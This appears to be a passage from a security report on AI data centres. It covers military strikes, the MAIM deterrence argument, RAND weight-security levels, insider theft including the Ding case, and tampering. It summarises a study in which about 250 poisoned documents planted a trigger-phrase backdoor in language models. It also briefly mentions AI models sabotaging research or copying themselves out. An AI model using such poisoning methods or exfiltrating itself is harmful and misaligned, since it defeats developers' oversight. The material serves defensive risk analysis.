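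### How many sites were hit

Published counts differ because they cover different things. The American Security Project and Abuwasel say that drones struck three AWS facilities in the Gulf, while AWS counts two direct hits and one near miss. Help Net Security's *AI sovereignty makes data centers strategic targets for cyber operations* attributes the damage in Bahrain to debris from a downed drone. Sources also differ on the date, which *In the Line of Fire* (Hickey, Glick and colleagues, 2026) gives as 2 March.

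The number of data centres hit in Russia rose through October as the attacks spread. AsiaOne's *Ukraine steps up strikes on Russia's tech infrastructure* (2026) counts three, all belonging to Yandex. By November, TechRadar's *Ukrainian drone strikes hit Russian data centers across six regions* listed sites linked to Sberbank, the internet company VK and the Federal Tax Service among those hit.

| Place | Count | What it covers | Source |
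|---|---|---|---|
| Gulf | 2 facilities | Direct hits on 1 March | AWS, in Help Net Security |
| Gulf | 3 facilities | Direct hits and the damaged Bahrain site | American Security Project |
| Gulf | 3 zones | Zones impaired on 1 March | Abuwasel |
| Gulf | At least 5 zones | All zones affected by September | AWS statements |
| Russia | 3 sites | Yandex, 8–11 October | AsiaOne |
| Russia | 4 sites | Yandex and Sberbank, to 14 October | KSL |
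| Russia | About 5 sites | Yandex, Sberbank and VK, October | TechRadar |
| Russia | At least 6 sites | One or more in each of six regions, October | TechRadar |

The right count depends on the purpose. An analyst rating Iran's intent should count only the two direct hits, because Delo considers it unclear whether Iran meant to hit the Bahrain site. For estimating damage, all three facilities count equally. Ukrainian losses are harder to establish. The Russian reports together name up to eleven sites, but it is unclear whether MiroHost's data centre is one of them, and a claimed strike may have done little damage.

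### What the record does to the ratings

After 2026, the Defense Department's rule barely distinguishes one data centre from another. Because Russia now has a history of attacking data centres, every data centre that might matter to a US mission rates at least "significant". Under a strict reading, almost all of them already did, because the rule also counts attacks on supporting infrastructure, and Russia has been bombing Ukrainian power stations and substations since 2022. Awareness of a site's importance no longer distinguishes the largest campuses from one another either, because Epoch AI publishes a ranking of them.

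Only the "high" rating still distinguishes between sites, and private operators rarely see the intelligence needed to assign it. The near-peer rule also leaves out Iran, which is not normally considered a near-peer, so on that rule alone the AWS region in Bahrain could rate the same as an office server room in Ohio. The department's assessors would correct this with other material, including a DIA assessment of worldwide threats, but a company that borrowed only the rule would not.

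That DIA assessment covers what each near-peer can do and at what stage between peacetime competition and open war it is likely to do it. An operator can separate sites better by asking similar questions about any attacker: whether it can reach the site, when it would strike, and what it would gain from hitting this site instead of another. A data centre in Kyiv is within range of an enemy that is already attacking its neighbours. The example campus in the Midwest is within range of far fewer weapons, and an attack on it would probably begin or follow a much larger war.

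The annual chance of a military strike on a site is the chance of a war in which the enemy attacks data centres, multiplied by the chance that the site is hit in that war. The chance of a hit could be high. In four days, Ukraine struck three of Yandex's five large data centres. Suppose the example campus has a 1 per cent chance each year of being caught up in such a war, and a 30 per cent chance of being destroyed if it is. The annual chance of losing it is then 0.3 per cent. Rebuilding and one year of lost computing would cost about $5 billion, so the expected loss is about $15 million a year.

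The 1 per cent figure is a guess about world politics, and the site's own records cannot improve it. Nor can the five incidents in the decade to 2016, because they took place almost entirely in peacetime and included ordinary thefts. If the true figure were 0.1 or 3 per cent, the expected loss would be $1.5 million or $45 million, so an analyst should report the whole range.

### Why a state might choose a data centre

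Some motives for attacking a data centre would apply to any expensive building. *Iranian Data Strikes Shake Global Digital Infrastructure*, from the British defence think tank RUSI, suggests that Iran wanted to restore deterrence, hurt America's Gulf allies and deplete their air defences. The IRGC itself claimed that the AWS sites supported the enemy's military and intelligence work.

RUSI notes that AWS and Google have long-term contracts with Israel's military, and that both companies share a $9 billion cloud contract with the US defence department, along with Microsoft and Oracle. But these contracts do not show which data centres do the military work. Cobb County Courier's *Why Iran targeted Amazon data centers* cites research that US rules require cloud companies to keep military data inside the United States or on the department's bases unless they have special authorisation. The Intercept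 (2026) reported that it was unclear whether the damaged AWS sites did any military work or whether their loss hindered any army.

The IRGC's claim matters to a threat model even if it was false. If an attacker chooses targets by their owner, a company's military contract raises the threat to every site it owns within range, including those that serve only shops and banks. About a month after the strikes, Iran named Microsoft, Google, Apple, Meta and Nvidia as possible targets. It also threatened the Stargate AI campus in the UAE but did not attack it.

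A second motive is to hold back a rival's AI. Reuters said Ukraine's October strikes appeared to target Russia's AI ambitions. The choice of sites partly supports this, since two of them held all of Yandex's supercomputers and Balakovo is due to house Russia's largest in 2027. But Yandex's biggest site, at Grabtsevo, held none, and Ukraine says it was responding to attacks on Ukrainian data centres. The two countries have also attacked each other's refineries, ports and e-commerce companies, so AI need not have been the reason.

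### Sabotage between AI rivals

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), the AI safety researcher Dan Hendrycks, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, argue that if one state came close to building AI far more capable than people, its rivals would have a reason to sabotage the project. The state might use the AI to dominate them, or lose control of it and endanger everyone. If every state expected sabotage, none would gain by racing ahead. They call this result "mutual assured AI malfunction" (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction.

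They describe a ladder of possible actions that starts with spying, moves up to covert and then open cyberattacks on training runs or their power and cooling, and ends with physical attacks on data centres. They recommend building large AI sites away from cities, so that an attack would kill fewer people and be less likely to lead to a wider war.

If they are right, the threat is concentrated on a few campuses. A state would have good reason to sabotage a data centre running the training job that might decide the contest, but little reason to attack one that serves finished models to office workers. The danger would also grow as a project neared success, so a rating made at the start of a training run could be too low by the end.

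Critics doubt that rivals could tell when to act. Satellites can show a new campus but not how good the model inside it is, and a software breakthrough might need no new buildings. Supporters can reply that staff talk, that intelligence agencies can break into companies' networks, and that deterrence needs only a real chance of discovery. This reply is reasonable as far as deterrence goes, but a state acting on partial evidence is more likely to make mistakes and might sabotage an ordinary training run.

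The threat may also not be credible. A missile strike on a campus in a nuclear-armed country could bring retaliation far worse than falling behind in AI. The lower rungs of the ladder partly avoid this problem because they are deniable. The Help Net Security article on AI sovereignty, which describes Clancy and Naugle's model of such a contest, also notes that cyber intrusions leave less evidence of who was responsible than physical strikes. If states prefer covert methods for this reason, an AI operator in peacetime should worry more about sabotage of its cooling controls than about missile strikes.

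Covert sabotage might also achieve too little. If the owner of the example campus keeps a copy of its checkpoints elsewhere, a broken cooling system delays its work by weeks but doesn't destroy the model. Supporters can say that weeks of delay may be enough for diplomacy, and that a very large cluster is hard to replace. But repeated delays would encourage the owner to spread its machines over more sites and hide them better.

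One weakness of the comparison with nuclear deterrence is that nuclear retaliation follows an attack, whereas MAIM relies on acting before the rival succeeds, which rewards moving early. Israel's 1981 bombing of Iraq's Osirak reactor is a closer parallel. It destroyed the reactor, but historians still disagree about whether it slowed Iraq's pursuit of a bomb or drove Iraq to start a larger secret programme.

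The strikes of 2026 do not settle this argument, because Iran, Russia and Ukraine were already at war and none of them was trying to stop a leading AI project. The Council on Foreign Relations expects the loss of Yandex's sites to have minimal effect on the global AI race. But the strikes do show that fairly cheap drones can disable large sites far from the front.

### When a data centre is a lawful target

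In an armed conflict, the law allows attacks only on combatants and military objectives. Any object that is not a military objective is civilian. There is no agreed list of protected buildings, and calling a site "critical" or "essential" does not change its status, as Just Security, an American law journal, points out. The same rules bind both sides, whoever started the war.

A data centre becomes a military objective if it meets two conditions. It must make an effective contribution to military action, through its present use or intended purpose, and destroying, capturing or disabling it must offer a definite military advantage in the circumstances at the time. ICT4Peace's *Bombing Clouds* (2026) applies this test to the AWS strikes.

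If the example campus trained only a commercial chatbot, it would fail the first part. If it ran software that helped an army choose targets, it would probably pass both, even if 95 per cent of its work was civilian. *Clouds of war*, from the United Nations' disarmament research institute (UNIDIR), also concludes that a data centre with both military and civilian users may be a legitimate target. A site under construction for a military customer could qualify through its intended purpose. The hardest case is a campus whose only link to a war is the tax its owner pays. The US military's legal manual allows attacks on some economic assets that sustain a war effort, but many other governments and scholars reject this view.

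An attack on a site that passes the test can still be unlawful. The attacker must do what is feasible to check the target beforehand and to limit civilian harm, and must not attack if the expected harm would be excessive compared with the military advantage. For a cloud site, that harm could include failed payments and hospitals losing access to records, though lawyers disagree about how much of this indirect harm counts. According to the American Security Project, Iranian state media said the AWS strikes were meant to investigate whether the sites did military work, but the law requires an attacker to establish that before striking.

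Lawyers disagree about the legality of the AWS strikes. Opinio Juris' *AWS in the Cross-Hairs* (2026) calls them likely war crimes. ICT4Peace argues more cautiously that the public record does not show they were lawful. SMEX, a digital rights group based in Beirut, would go further than current law and treat data centres in general as unlawful targets. It also wants operators to take precautions so that their sites do not become lawful targets. The most obvious precaution is to keep military work out of buildings that serve civilians.

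This law applies only once an armed conflict exists. A missile strike on a rival's training run in peacetime would fall under the United Nations Charter, which bans the use of force except in self-defence or with the Security Council's approval. A state claiming self-defence would struggle to show that an unfinished AI model amounted to an armed attack.

### The design basis threat

Neither the law nor the ratings specify how strong an attack a data centre should be able to withstand. In the nuclear industry, a design basis threat describes the attackers that each plant must be able to defeat. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) bases security requirements on its assessment of plants' vulnerabilities and the consequences of an attack, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Nuclear Power Plant Security and Vulnerabilities* (2014). The NRC's published description includes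 vehicle bombs, cyberattacks, and one or more teams of trained attackers with automatic weapons and explosives, perhaps helped by an insider. The exact numbers are secret. The NRC tests plants with mock assaults.

With this approach, nobody has to estimate how likely an attack is. The regulator decides which attackers the plant must be able to stop, and the owner builds to that standard, as an engineer designs a bridge for a given load.

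NRC's *Attacks and destructive acts by enemies of the United States* limits this duty. An applicant for a reactor licence need not design the plant to withstand attacks by an enemy of the country, whether a foreign government or another person. The regulator at the time adopted the rule in 1967 after an objector argued that a planned reactor in Florida needed protection against attack from Cuba. It considered such protection a job for the armed forces, and a federal court agreed in 1968.

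There is a good case for dividing the duty the same way at AI sites. A company cannot negotiate with Iran, and it has no access to the intelligence that would warn it of a strike. Stokel-Walker notes that aviation law usually forbids a company to jam or shoot down a drone without official permission. Governments also do more than companies to create the risk of war. No private building can withstand every weapon a large state has, so without a limit on its duty, an operator could not know when it had done enough.

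But the division works for reactors partly because nuclear plants have a regulator, a written standard and a government that has accepted the remaining duty. AI data centres in the United States have no equivalent. The American Security Project finds that they are not a separate sector of critical infrastructure and that no federal standard sets a minimum for their physical security. It also finds that no legal framework defines what the government owes to American-linked AI sites abroad. If an operator left defence against hostile states to the government, nobody might therefore provide it.

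Companies also have more influence over the danger than the nuclear comparison suggests. They choose whether to build within range of Iranian drones and whether to put military customers in the same halls as banks. If taxpayers covered the whole risk of war, companies would have less reason to choose carefully. The public interest also differs, because a damaged reactor can spread radiation over its neighbours, while much of the loss from a ruined training campus falls on its owner.

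Russia has moved in the opposite direction. A decree President Putin issued in August 2026 lets the state take over the administration of poorly protected facilities, which pressures owners to defend their sites even against a foreign army. After the October strikes, Russia's digital ministry began talks with the military about protecting data centres, so owners may not have to defend them alone.

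The nuclear rule divides attackers by who they are, which is its greatest weakness for this purpose. Guards facing a man with a rifle cannot tell whether a foreign government is paying him, and a small drone could belong to an army, a hired criminal or a local activist. Dividing the duty by type of attack would be more practical for an AI site. The owner of the example campus might have to withstand a few armed intruders, a vehicle bomb, rifle fire at its transformers and small commercial drones, whoever sent them. The government would have to stop missiles and long-range military drones.

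The owner would still need a plan for a strike that the government failed to stop. The NRC does not expect nuclear plants to shoot down airliners, but since 2009 it has required designers of new reactors to assess the effects of a crash and limit the damage. For an AI campus, the equivalent would include keeping copies of its data where the same attack could not reach them.

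## Rating theft, insiders and tampering

An attacker can copy a model's weights, plant false training data or hide in a cooling controller without stopping or slowing the data centre. Such attacks do not appear in Meta's logs of interruptions or the Uptime Institute's survey of outages, so analysts have to rate them separately.

Records of known thefts are a poor guide to how often theft happens. Many national security experts told RAND, a US research organisation, that the vast majority of the best-resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public (RAND, 2024). Suppose ten AI developers have gone five years without discovering a theft of weights. If developers notice every theft, the reasoning used earlier for battery fires implies that the true rate is probably below 3 thefts in 50 developer-years, or 0.06 a year for each developer. If they notice only one in ten, the limit rises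 to 0.6 a year, or more than one theft every two years.

### RAND's scale

RAND's report *Securing AI Model Weights* starts from attackers' resources instead of past thefts. RAND interviewed 32 experts from governments, AI companies and the security industry, and defined five levels of "operational capacity" (OC). Each has a matching security level (SL), the protection a system needs against operations of that size.

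| Attacker level | Typical attacker | Approximate limits of the operation | Matching security level |
|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateur | One person, several days, $1,000 | SL1 |
| OC2 | Professional looking for easy targets | One person, several weeks, $10,000 | SL2 |
| OC3 | Criminal group or insider | Ten people, several months, $1 million | SL3 |
| OC4 | Leading state service, standard operation | 100 people, one year, $10 million | SL4 |
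| OC5 | Leading state service, top-priority operation | 1,000 people, several years, $1 billion | SL5 |

The levels describe individual operations, so the same intelligence service can appear at both OC4 and OC5. RAND estimates that the most capable countries can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year, but only a handful at OC5. Insiders have far less money and skill than criminal groups, but RAND puts both at OC3 because defending against them takes a similar investment.

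An assessor rates a site by comparing its protections with RAND's benchmark for each level. SL2 is mainly ordinary good practice, applied everywhere. At SL3, few people can reach the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. SL4 adds hardware-enforced limits on how fast data can leave. At SL5, the weights sit on a completely isolated network, except when they are serving users. Each level also requires all the protections of the levels below it. Strength in one area does not make up for a gap in another, so if the example campus kept its weights in SL4 storage but left an old copy on a test server, a thief would take the old copy. RAND offers the benchmarks as guidance, not as a compliance standard.

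The limit on outgoing data works because weights are large. A connection of 100 gigabits a second could carry a one-terabyte file out of the campus in 80 seconds. At one megabyte a second, the same copy would take more than eleven days, which gives the owner time to notice. Some of RAND's experts thought this measure extremely useful and compatible with normal work, while others called it ineffective and very disruptive. The limit should suit a training campus better than a site that sends answers to users all day.

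RAND also asks for two independent layers of security at SL3, four at SL4 and eight at SL5. If an attacker has a 20 per cent chance of getting through each layer, the chance of getting through four independent layers is 0.16 per cent. But if one administrator can switch off all four, a thief only needs to recruit that administrator.

The experts agreed closely on SL1 and SL2 but not on the higher levels. Some believed the SL3 measures would stop any attacker, while others believed no system could seriously hinder an OC5 operation. A rating against a criminal group is therefore better supported than one against a state.

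### Where developers stand

Companies have begun to describe their security in similar terms. Google DeepMind's safety framework recommends protection between roughly SL2 and SL4, depending on what a model can do, but this does not show what the company has built. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, a forum post, quotes Anthropic's claim that it is currently "highly protected against most attackers' attempts at stealing model weights", including attempts by organised criminals and corporate spies. Those attackers belong at OC3, so the claim does not extend to a determined state.

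There is little evidence from outside the companies about how secure they are. The essay *Closing the AI Security Gap* puts the leading developers at about SL3, but this is a judgement that isn't based on an inspection. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* gave failing grades to xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral, but the grades cover safety as a whole and are weak evidence of how hard a company's weights are to copy.

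According to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a hacker reportedly got into OpenAI's internal messaging system in 2023 and took information about its technology. In April 2026, a contractor's access reportedly let unauthorised people reach Anthropic's Mythos Preview model on the day of its limited release. Reaching a model is less serious than taking its weights, because the owner can cut off the intruders once it finds them. But a company can be exposed through a contractor even if its own network meets a high security standard.

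RAND concluded in 2024 that SL5 was not yet possible. The SL5 Task Force, a non-profit group founded in March 2025, wants developers to be able to reach it by 2028 or 2029. Its draft *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) concentrates on buildings, chips and other items that take years to prepare, so that a company could switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Security chiefs at Anthropic and OpenAI contributed, but according to the draft this does not imply their endorsement.

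The draft puts the weights in isolated enclaves inside a network with no outside connections. Each enclave must sit in a single facility, and large transfers between enclaves must travel on encrypted physical media. Thiergart and colleagues acknowledge that this may make it infeasible to train one model across distant sites. These requirements therefore make it harder to follow the advice to spread machines out as protection from missiles.

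Chips are another obstacle. Nvidia's Blackwell accelerators rely on a protected area of the server's main processor to keep their memory private. Chipmakers also exclude physical attacks from their threat models. Thiergart and colleagues want accelerators that can protect the weights even if an intruder controls the rest of the server. They also doubt that private companies can vet staff well enough without government help.

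Sites that only run finished models may be easier to secure. RAND's *Highly Secure Inference Data Centers* presents a design for such sites and argues that operators could build it today with proven technology. The design requires fixed software, limited connections and restricted physical access. Researchers on a training campus change their code constantly, so they could not work under the same rules.

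### Malicious, coerced and careless insiders

Insiders begin with access that outsiders may spend months trying to get. The American Security Project cites industry surveys in which insiders caused five times as many breaches as outsiders. It also notes that no federal rule requires background checks for everyone with access to an AI data centre, although sites that host federal systems have some requirements.

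A malicious insider acts for money, ambition or revenge, while a coerced one gives in to threats, perhaps against relatives abroad, and may have passed every background check. RAND's experts gave bribery and extortion the same scores. Against a company with only basic security, they gave a criminal group a 60 to 80 per cent chance of success and a top-priority state operation more than 80 per cent. They counted an attempt as a success if it brought the attacker closer to the weights, even if the attacker did not obtain them.

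Careless insiders mean no harm, but attackers can exploit their mistakes. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study of how to protect research ideas, reports that experts ranked human intelligence (gathering secrets through people) as the most important threat. Their concerns included employees who reveal secrets in casual conversation or conference talks. They also judged that even amateurs could exploit exposed passwords and badly configured systems, because such attacks depend mainly on the victim's mistakes. Under NIST's scheme, an exposed password starts as an accident and becomes part of an adversarial event once an attacker uses it.

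Thiergart and colleagues add AI models that might sabotage research or copy themselves out, which they treat as a distinct form of insider threat.

### The Linwei Ding case

Google hired Linwei Ding as a software engineer in 2019 and gave him access to confidential information about its AI supercomputers. He began uploading files to a personal Google Cloud account in May 2022 and continued for almost a year, according to NDTV Profit's *Who Is Linwei Ding?*. The files covered the design of Google's own AI chips, its GPU systems, its networking hardware and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one machine. The first indictment cited more than 500 files, and a later one cited more than 1,000. At trial, prosecutors presented evidence about more than 2,000 pages.

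During this time a Chinese start-up, Rongshu, offered to make Ding its chief technology officer, and in 2023 he founded his own company in China. Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup* quotes a proposal in one of the company's documents to "replicate and upgrade" Google's computing platform. Prosecutors said that while he was in China, an intern used Ding's badge at Google to make it look as if he was in the office. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he left Google, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

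A San Francisco jury convicted Ding in January 2026 of seven counts of economic espionage and seven of stealing trade secrets. An FBI official called it the first conviction for AI-related economic espionage (The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026)). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported on 20 August that the judge had thrown out the economic espionage part of the verdict because he found too little evidence that Ding knew or intended, when he took the files, that the Chinese government would benefit.

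The seven trade-secret convictions stood. On 1 September the judge sentenced Ding to one day less than a year in prison, above the standard range of zero to six months. Ding must also pay more than $189,000 in restitution and a $25,000 fine, according to Business Today's *Ex Google engineer booked for stealing secret AI chip technology*. He is appealing, according to MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding’s company sanctioned over US AI trade-secret theft*. In October the United States imposed sanctions on five Chinese entities tied to him (Hess, 2026, *US sanctions five Chinese entities over trade secret theft*).

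For a threat model, the amount of data stolen matters as much as the thief's motive. Two thousand pages might fill only a few megabytes, which would pass in seconds through a limit on outgoing data designed to stop a terabyte of weights. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues make the same point about research ideas in general. Because these ideas are in code, documents and people's heads, a company cannot lock them in one place and has to limit how much each employee knows.

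The overturned counts also show how hard it is to assign an attacker to a category. After a long investigation and an eleven-day trial, the judge found no adequate proof that Ding had meant to help a government. An analyst with a few suspicious log entries has much less evidence, so recording "insider, sponsor unknown" is safer than choosing between OC3 and OC4 too early.

### Why the same access leads to errors and sabotage

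An engineer who can delete old checkpoints to free up storage can also delete the only good one, by mistake or on purpose. Technicians at CyrusOne stopped a futures market by mishandling the cooling towers, which took only permission to work on the equipment and no special skill. A saboteur with that permission could have done the same thing deliberately and blamed the procedure.

The number of people with access therefore affects both risks. Suppose 200 employees of the example campus can reach the weights, and each has a 0.1 per cent chance a year of stealing them or helping someone else to. The chance that at least one will do so is 18 per cent a year, compared with 2 per cent if only 20 employees have access. If each also has a 1 per cent chance a year of making a serious mistake, the same cut in access lowers the chance of at least one mistake from 87 to 18 per cent. These rates are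 invented, but the size of the reductions explains why some of RAND's experts insisted on limiting access to a few dozen people. Others thought such a deep cut was unnecessary or unworkable.

Someone who makes a mistake usually reports it or at least leaves the logs alone, whereas a saboteur chooses the most damaging moment and may hide the evidence. Past error rates therefore do not show how much damage one employee could do deliberately.

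### Tampering with equipment and controls

RAND designed its security levels to address the theft of model weights and did not cover sabotage. A campus at SL3 may therefore still have poorly guarded pumps.

Tampering can begin before equipment is delivered. According to the American Security Project, power distribution units, cooling controllers and fire-suppression controls come from a few vendors with opaque supply chains. US technology companies also buy circuit boards, optical transceivers and liquid-cooling parts from China. The country of origin shows which governments could pressure a supplier, but it is not evidence of tampering.

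Firmware, the built-in software that runs a device, deserves particular attention because many devices share it. A malicious update could spread as widely as the accidental bug in Meta's drives, and duplicate equipment would not protect against it. Altered chips could also produce wrong results that look like ordinary silent data corruption.

Brass-Gershovich and colleagues found that experts considered attacks through software suppliers feasible for attackers at every level, because AI developers depend heavily on open-source code that anyone can contribute to. The experts thought hardware was much harder for amateurs and lone professionals to compromise, since doing so requires physical access or a relationship with a manufacturer.

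Attackers can also get in through operational technology. In February 2024, the US cybersecurity agency CISA reported that China had kept access to American communications, energy, transport and water networks for at least five years, so that it could disrupt them in a conflict over Taiwan. The FBI identified about 200 affected organisations. The American Security Project reports that one was a small electricity and water utility in Littleton, Massachusetts, where the hacking group Volt Typhoon remained for ten months.

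Iranian hackers acted less patiently in November 2023, when they broke into controllers at a water authority in Aliquippa, Pennsylvania, and forced its staff to run the system by hand. Either intrusion would have mattered to the example campus if the campus had bought water or power from the victim, and its own security team could not have detected the intrusion.

An intruder who waits causes no outage and may take no valuable data, so there may be no loss to record in the register until the attack begins. The register should have one entry for hidden access, which may already exist, and another for the use of that access, which depends on politics. The American Security Project warns that an attack could also endanger the local grid, because attackers who controlled a site's workload could suddenly raise or lower its power demand by more than 100 MW.

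### Poisoned training data

Much of the text used to train language models comes from the public web, where an attacker can publish anything. Poisoning means planting documents that teach a model a hidden behaviour triggered by a particular word or phrase. Many researchers had assumed that an attacker would need to control a fixed share of the training data, which would make larger models harder to poison.

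Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, found that about 250 poisoned documents were enough to teach a model of any size they tested to produce gibberish after a trigger phrase, while 100 did not work reliably. They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion weights from scratch, and added 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents to the data.

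An attack using 250 documents worked on both the smallest and the largest model, although the largest was trained on about 260 billion tokens (short pieces of text), more than 20 times as many as the smallest. The 250 documents made up only 0.00016 per cent of the largest model's training text. If the attack had needed a constant share of the data, it would have taken about 5,400 documents to work on the largest model.

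The pattern may not hold for much larger models. A model with a trillion weights is about 77 times as large as the biggest in the study. Gibberish is also easy to teach and of little use to most attackers. Hidden behaviour that would serve a spy, such as writing code with a subtle weakness, might need many more documents. The experimenters put their documents directly into the training set, whereas a real attacker would have to get them past the developer's filters. The study also did not establish whether the behaviour would survive the further training that models receive before release.

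It does undermine the idea that size alone protects a model. Thiergart and colleagues would isolate all outside data until software and human reviewers had checked it, but they admit that current detection methods are inadequate against sophisticated attackers. If the owner of the example campus discovered after a ninety-day run that poisoned documents had been present from the first day, no clean checkpoint would exist. The owner would have to try to train the resulting behaviour out or repeat $432 million of computing.

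### Rating the example campus

The ratings below are for a campus that protects its weights at SL3, buys ordinary commercial chips and control systems, and trains partly on text from the web. They are judgements about one year in peacetime, and they combine the chance that an attacker tries with the chance that the attempt succeeds.

| Event | Criminal group (OC3) | State service (OC4) |
|---|---|---|
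| Copying the weights over the network | Low | High |
| Recruiting or coercing an insider | Moderate | High |
| Tampering with chips or firmware | Low | Moderate |
| Gaining access to power or cooling controls | Moderate | High |
| Using that access to stop the campus | Moderate | Low |
| Poisoning the training data | Low | Moderate, with little confidence |

The criminal group wants money, but it would struggle to sell the weights because a buyer would need many accelerators and would have to hide the model's origin. Threatening to publish the weights is a more plausible plan, and bribing an employee is the most likely way to get them. SL3 is meant to stop a group of this size. RAND's score of 60 to 80 per cent for bribery assumes a victim with only basic security, so the limited access and monitoring at SL3 justify lowering it to moderate.

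Criminals also have a reason to attack the cooling controls, since an owner who loses $4.8 million a day may pay quickly to get them back. Few gangs have the contacts and patience to alter chips. Anyone can publish poisoned documents, but it is hard to see how a gang would profit from them, so that rating is low.

SL3 was never meant to stop the state service, which can spend up to $10 million, about 2 per cent of the $432 million in computing that went into the weights. The service can also try to get its own candidates hired, and RAND's experts gave OC4 operations like this one a 40 to 60 per cent chance of succeeding at a company with basic security, compared with at most 20 per cent for criminals (RAND). A $1 billion OC5 operation would cost more than the training run, so it would make sense mainly for a state that cannot buy enough chips or believes the model could decide a larger contest.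 The real cost could be lower, because states reuse tools and access they have already paid for, as RAND points out.

The service could probably tamper with hardware, but the altered part would have to reach this particular campus, pass inspection and do something useful. Discovery could also ruin the supplier's exports. Volt Typhoon's record supports the high rating for access to the controls. The rating for a deliberate stoppage is low because using that access in peacetime would reveal it and invite retaliation, but it would have to rise sharply if war seemed likely.

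The rating for poisoning is the least certain of these. A state could easily place a few hundred documents on the web, but it could not test them on the owner's model, and no published experiment shows that they would produce a useful hidden behaviour in a model this large.

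## Telling an attack from an accident

When cooling fails on the example campus, staff can see a stopped pump and overheating racks, but not whether a state service has used its hidden access or a bearing has worn out. NIST gives a similar example of a server going offline, which could have hostile or innocent causes. Finding the cause can take months, but some decisions that depend on it must be made sooner.

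### Decisions that depend on the cause

If the pump failed by accident, staff should restart it as soon as they safely can, because every idle hour costs the campus $200,000. If someone stopped it deliberately, a quick repair can destroy evidence, because restarting a controller may erase its memory and reinstalling its software overwrites whatever an intruder changed. The intruder may also still have access and could stop the pump again. Faults can recur too, but an attacker can wait until the backup is in use. AWS lost a second zone in Bahrain a month after the first.

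The suspected cause also affects what the operator has to report. Under the EU's NIS2 directive, operators must send the authorities a first warning within 24 hours of learning about a significant incident, and say whether they suspect a malicious act. A fuller notification is due within 72 hours, and a final report with the likely root cause about a month later.

Insurance coverage can also depend on the cause. Caplan-Fisher (2026), in *Amazon loses $150M after drones hit its data centers*, quotes Tom Harper, a specialist at the broker Gallagher: "Typically, a policy excludes war." Customer credits after the Iranian strikes reportedly cost Amazon about $150 million. Harper was describing policies in general, so his remark is weak evidence of what Amazon's contract covered.

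Owners can buy separate cover for war and political violence. *The cost of ‘war insurance’ in the Gulf has risen 1,900%* (Hoffman, 2026) reports that a $100 million policy of this kind cost $250,000 a year before the war and $5 million by April 2026. Even before the war, a data-centre developer could buy at most $3 billion of cover for one property, slightly less than the cost of rebuilding the example campus.

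An owner with both kinds of policy could face two insurers who each argue that the other should pay. Osborne Clarke's *Middle East conflict raises coverage considerations for insurance policyholders* (2026) warns that exclusions vary widely between types of policy and that some depend on whether a state was responsible. If an unidentified hacker stopped the pumps, the claim might depend on evidence that only an intelligence agency holds.

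These rules give people a reason to prefer calling an incident an accident or an attack. An owner whose policy excludes war would rather report a fire than an attack, while a contractor whose technician closed the wrong valve would rather report sabotage. *When Geopolitics Disrupts the Cloud*, by the law firm McGuireWoods, notes that recovery on a claim can depend on how the owner frames it from the first day.

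Governments may also retaliate based on such judgements, as Ukraine says it did when it struck Yandex. The Council on Foreign Relations reports that in October 2026 Iran's security chief warned that data centres and the subsea cables connected to them would be targets if fighting resumed. In those circumstances, a government that mistook a transformer fire for an attack might retaliate.

### How much a warning sign proves

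Suppose that sabotage causes 1 in every 1,000 serious outages. A warning sign, such as an unexplained login to the cooling controls just before the failure, appears in 90 per cent of sabotage cases and 2 per cent of accidents. When an engineer finds the sign, the probability of sabotage is only about 4 per cent, although the engineer might think it almost certain.

Out of 100,000 serious outages, 100 are sabotage, and the sign appears in 90 of them. The other 99,900 are accidents, and the sign appears in 2 per cent of those, or 1,998. The sign therefore appears in 2,088 outages, of which 90 are sabotage, so an engineer who sees it is looking at sabotage 4.3 per cent of the time.

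Bayes' rule gives the same answer more quickly. Before the sign appears, the odds of sabotage are 1 to 999. The sign is 45 times as common in sabotage as in accidents, so the odds become 45 to 999. This ratio measures the strength of the evidence. If the sign also appeared in 90 per cent of accidents, the ratio would be 1 and the sign would not be evidence either way, however suspicious it looked.

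If the sign is missing, the probability of sabotage falls to about 0.01 per cent, assuming the attackers are careless. A state service that deletes login records might leave the sign in just 20 per cent of its operations. The sign's absence would then lower the probability only from 0.10 to 0.08 per cent.

A second sign of the same strength would raise the probability of sabotage from 4 to 67 per cent if the two signs were independent, but often they are not. A contractor doing unannounced maintenance, for example, might cause both an unexplained login and a changed temperature setting. If the second sign appeared in half of the accidents that showed the first, and in 90 per cent of the sabotage cases that did, finding both would raise the probability only to about 7.5 per cent.

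War changes the result much more because it changes the starting odds. The price of war insurance in the Gulf rose twentyfold. This is a crude guide to the danger, since insurers also charge more when few of them want to sell. If the share of outages due to sabotage rose by the same factor, it would go from 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 50. The table keeps the same sign and changes only that share.

| Share of outages caused by sabotage | Probability if the sign appears | Probability if it does not |
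|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.3% | 0.01% |
| 1 in 50 | 48% | 0.2% |
| 1 in 10 | 83% | 1.1% |

War can also make the sign less reliable, because nervous staff report more oddities and emergency work produces more unplanned logins. If the sign appeared in 10 per cent of accidents instead of 2 per cent, the middle figure would drop from 48 per cent to about 16 per cent.

The figure of 1 in 1,000 cannot apply to everyday chip faults. The example campus has about one every half hour, or 17,500 a year, so the figure would imply 17 or 18 acts of sabotage a year. Raising an alarm whenever a chip fault showed the sign would also produce about 350 false alarms a year. An analyst therefore needs a separate starting figure for each kind of event, and a very low one for a single failed GPU.

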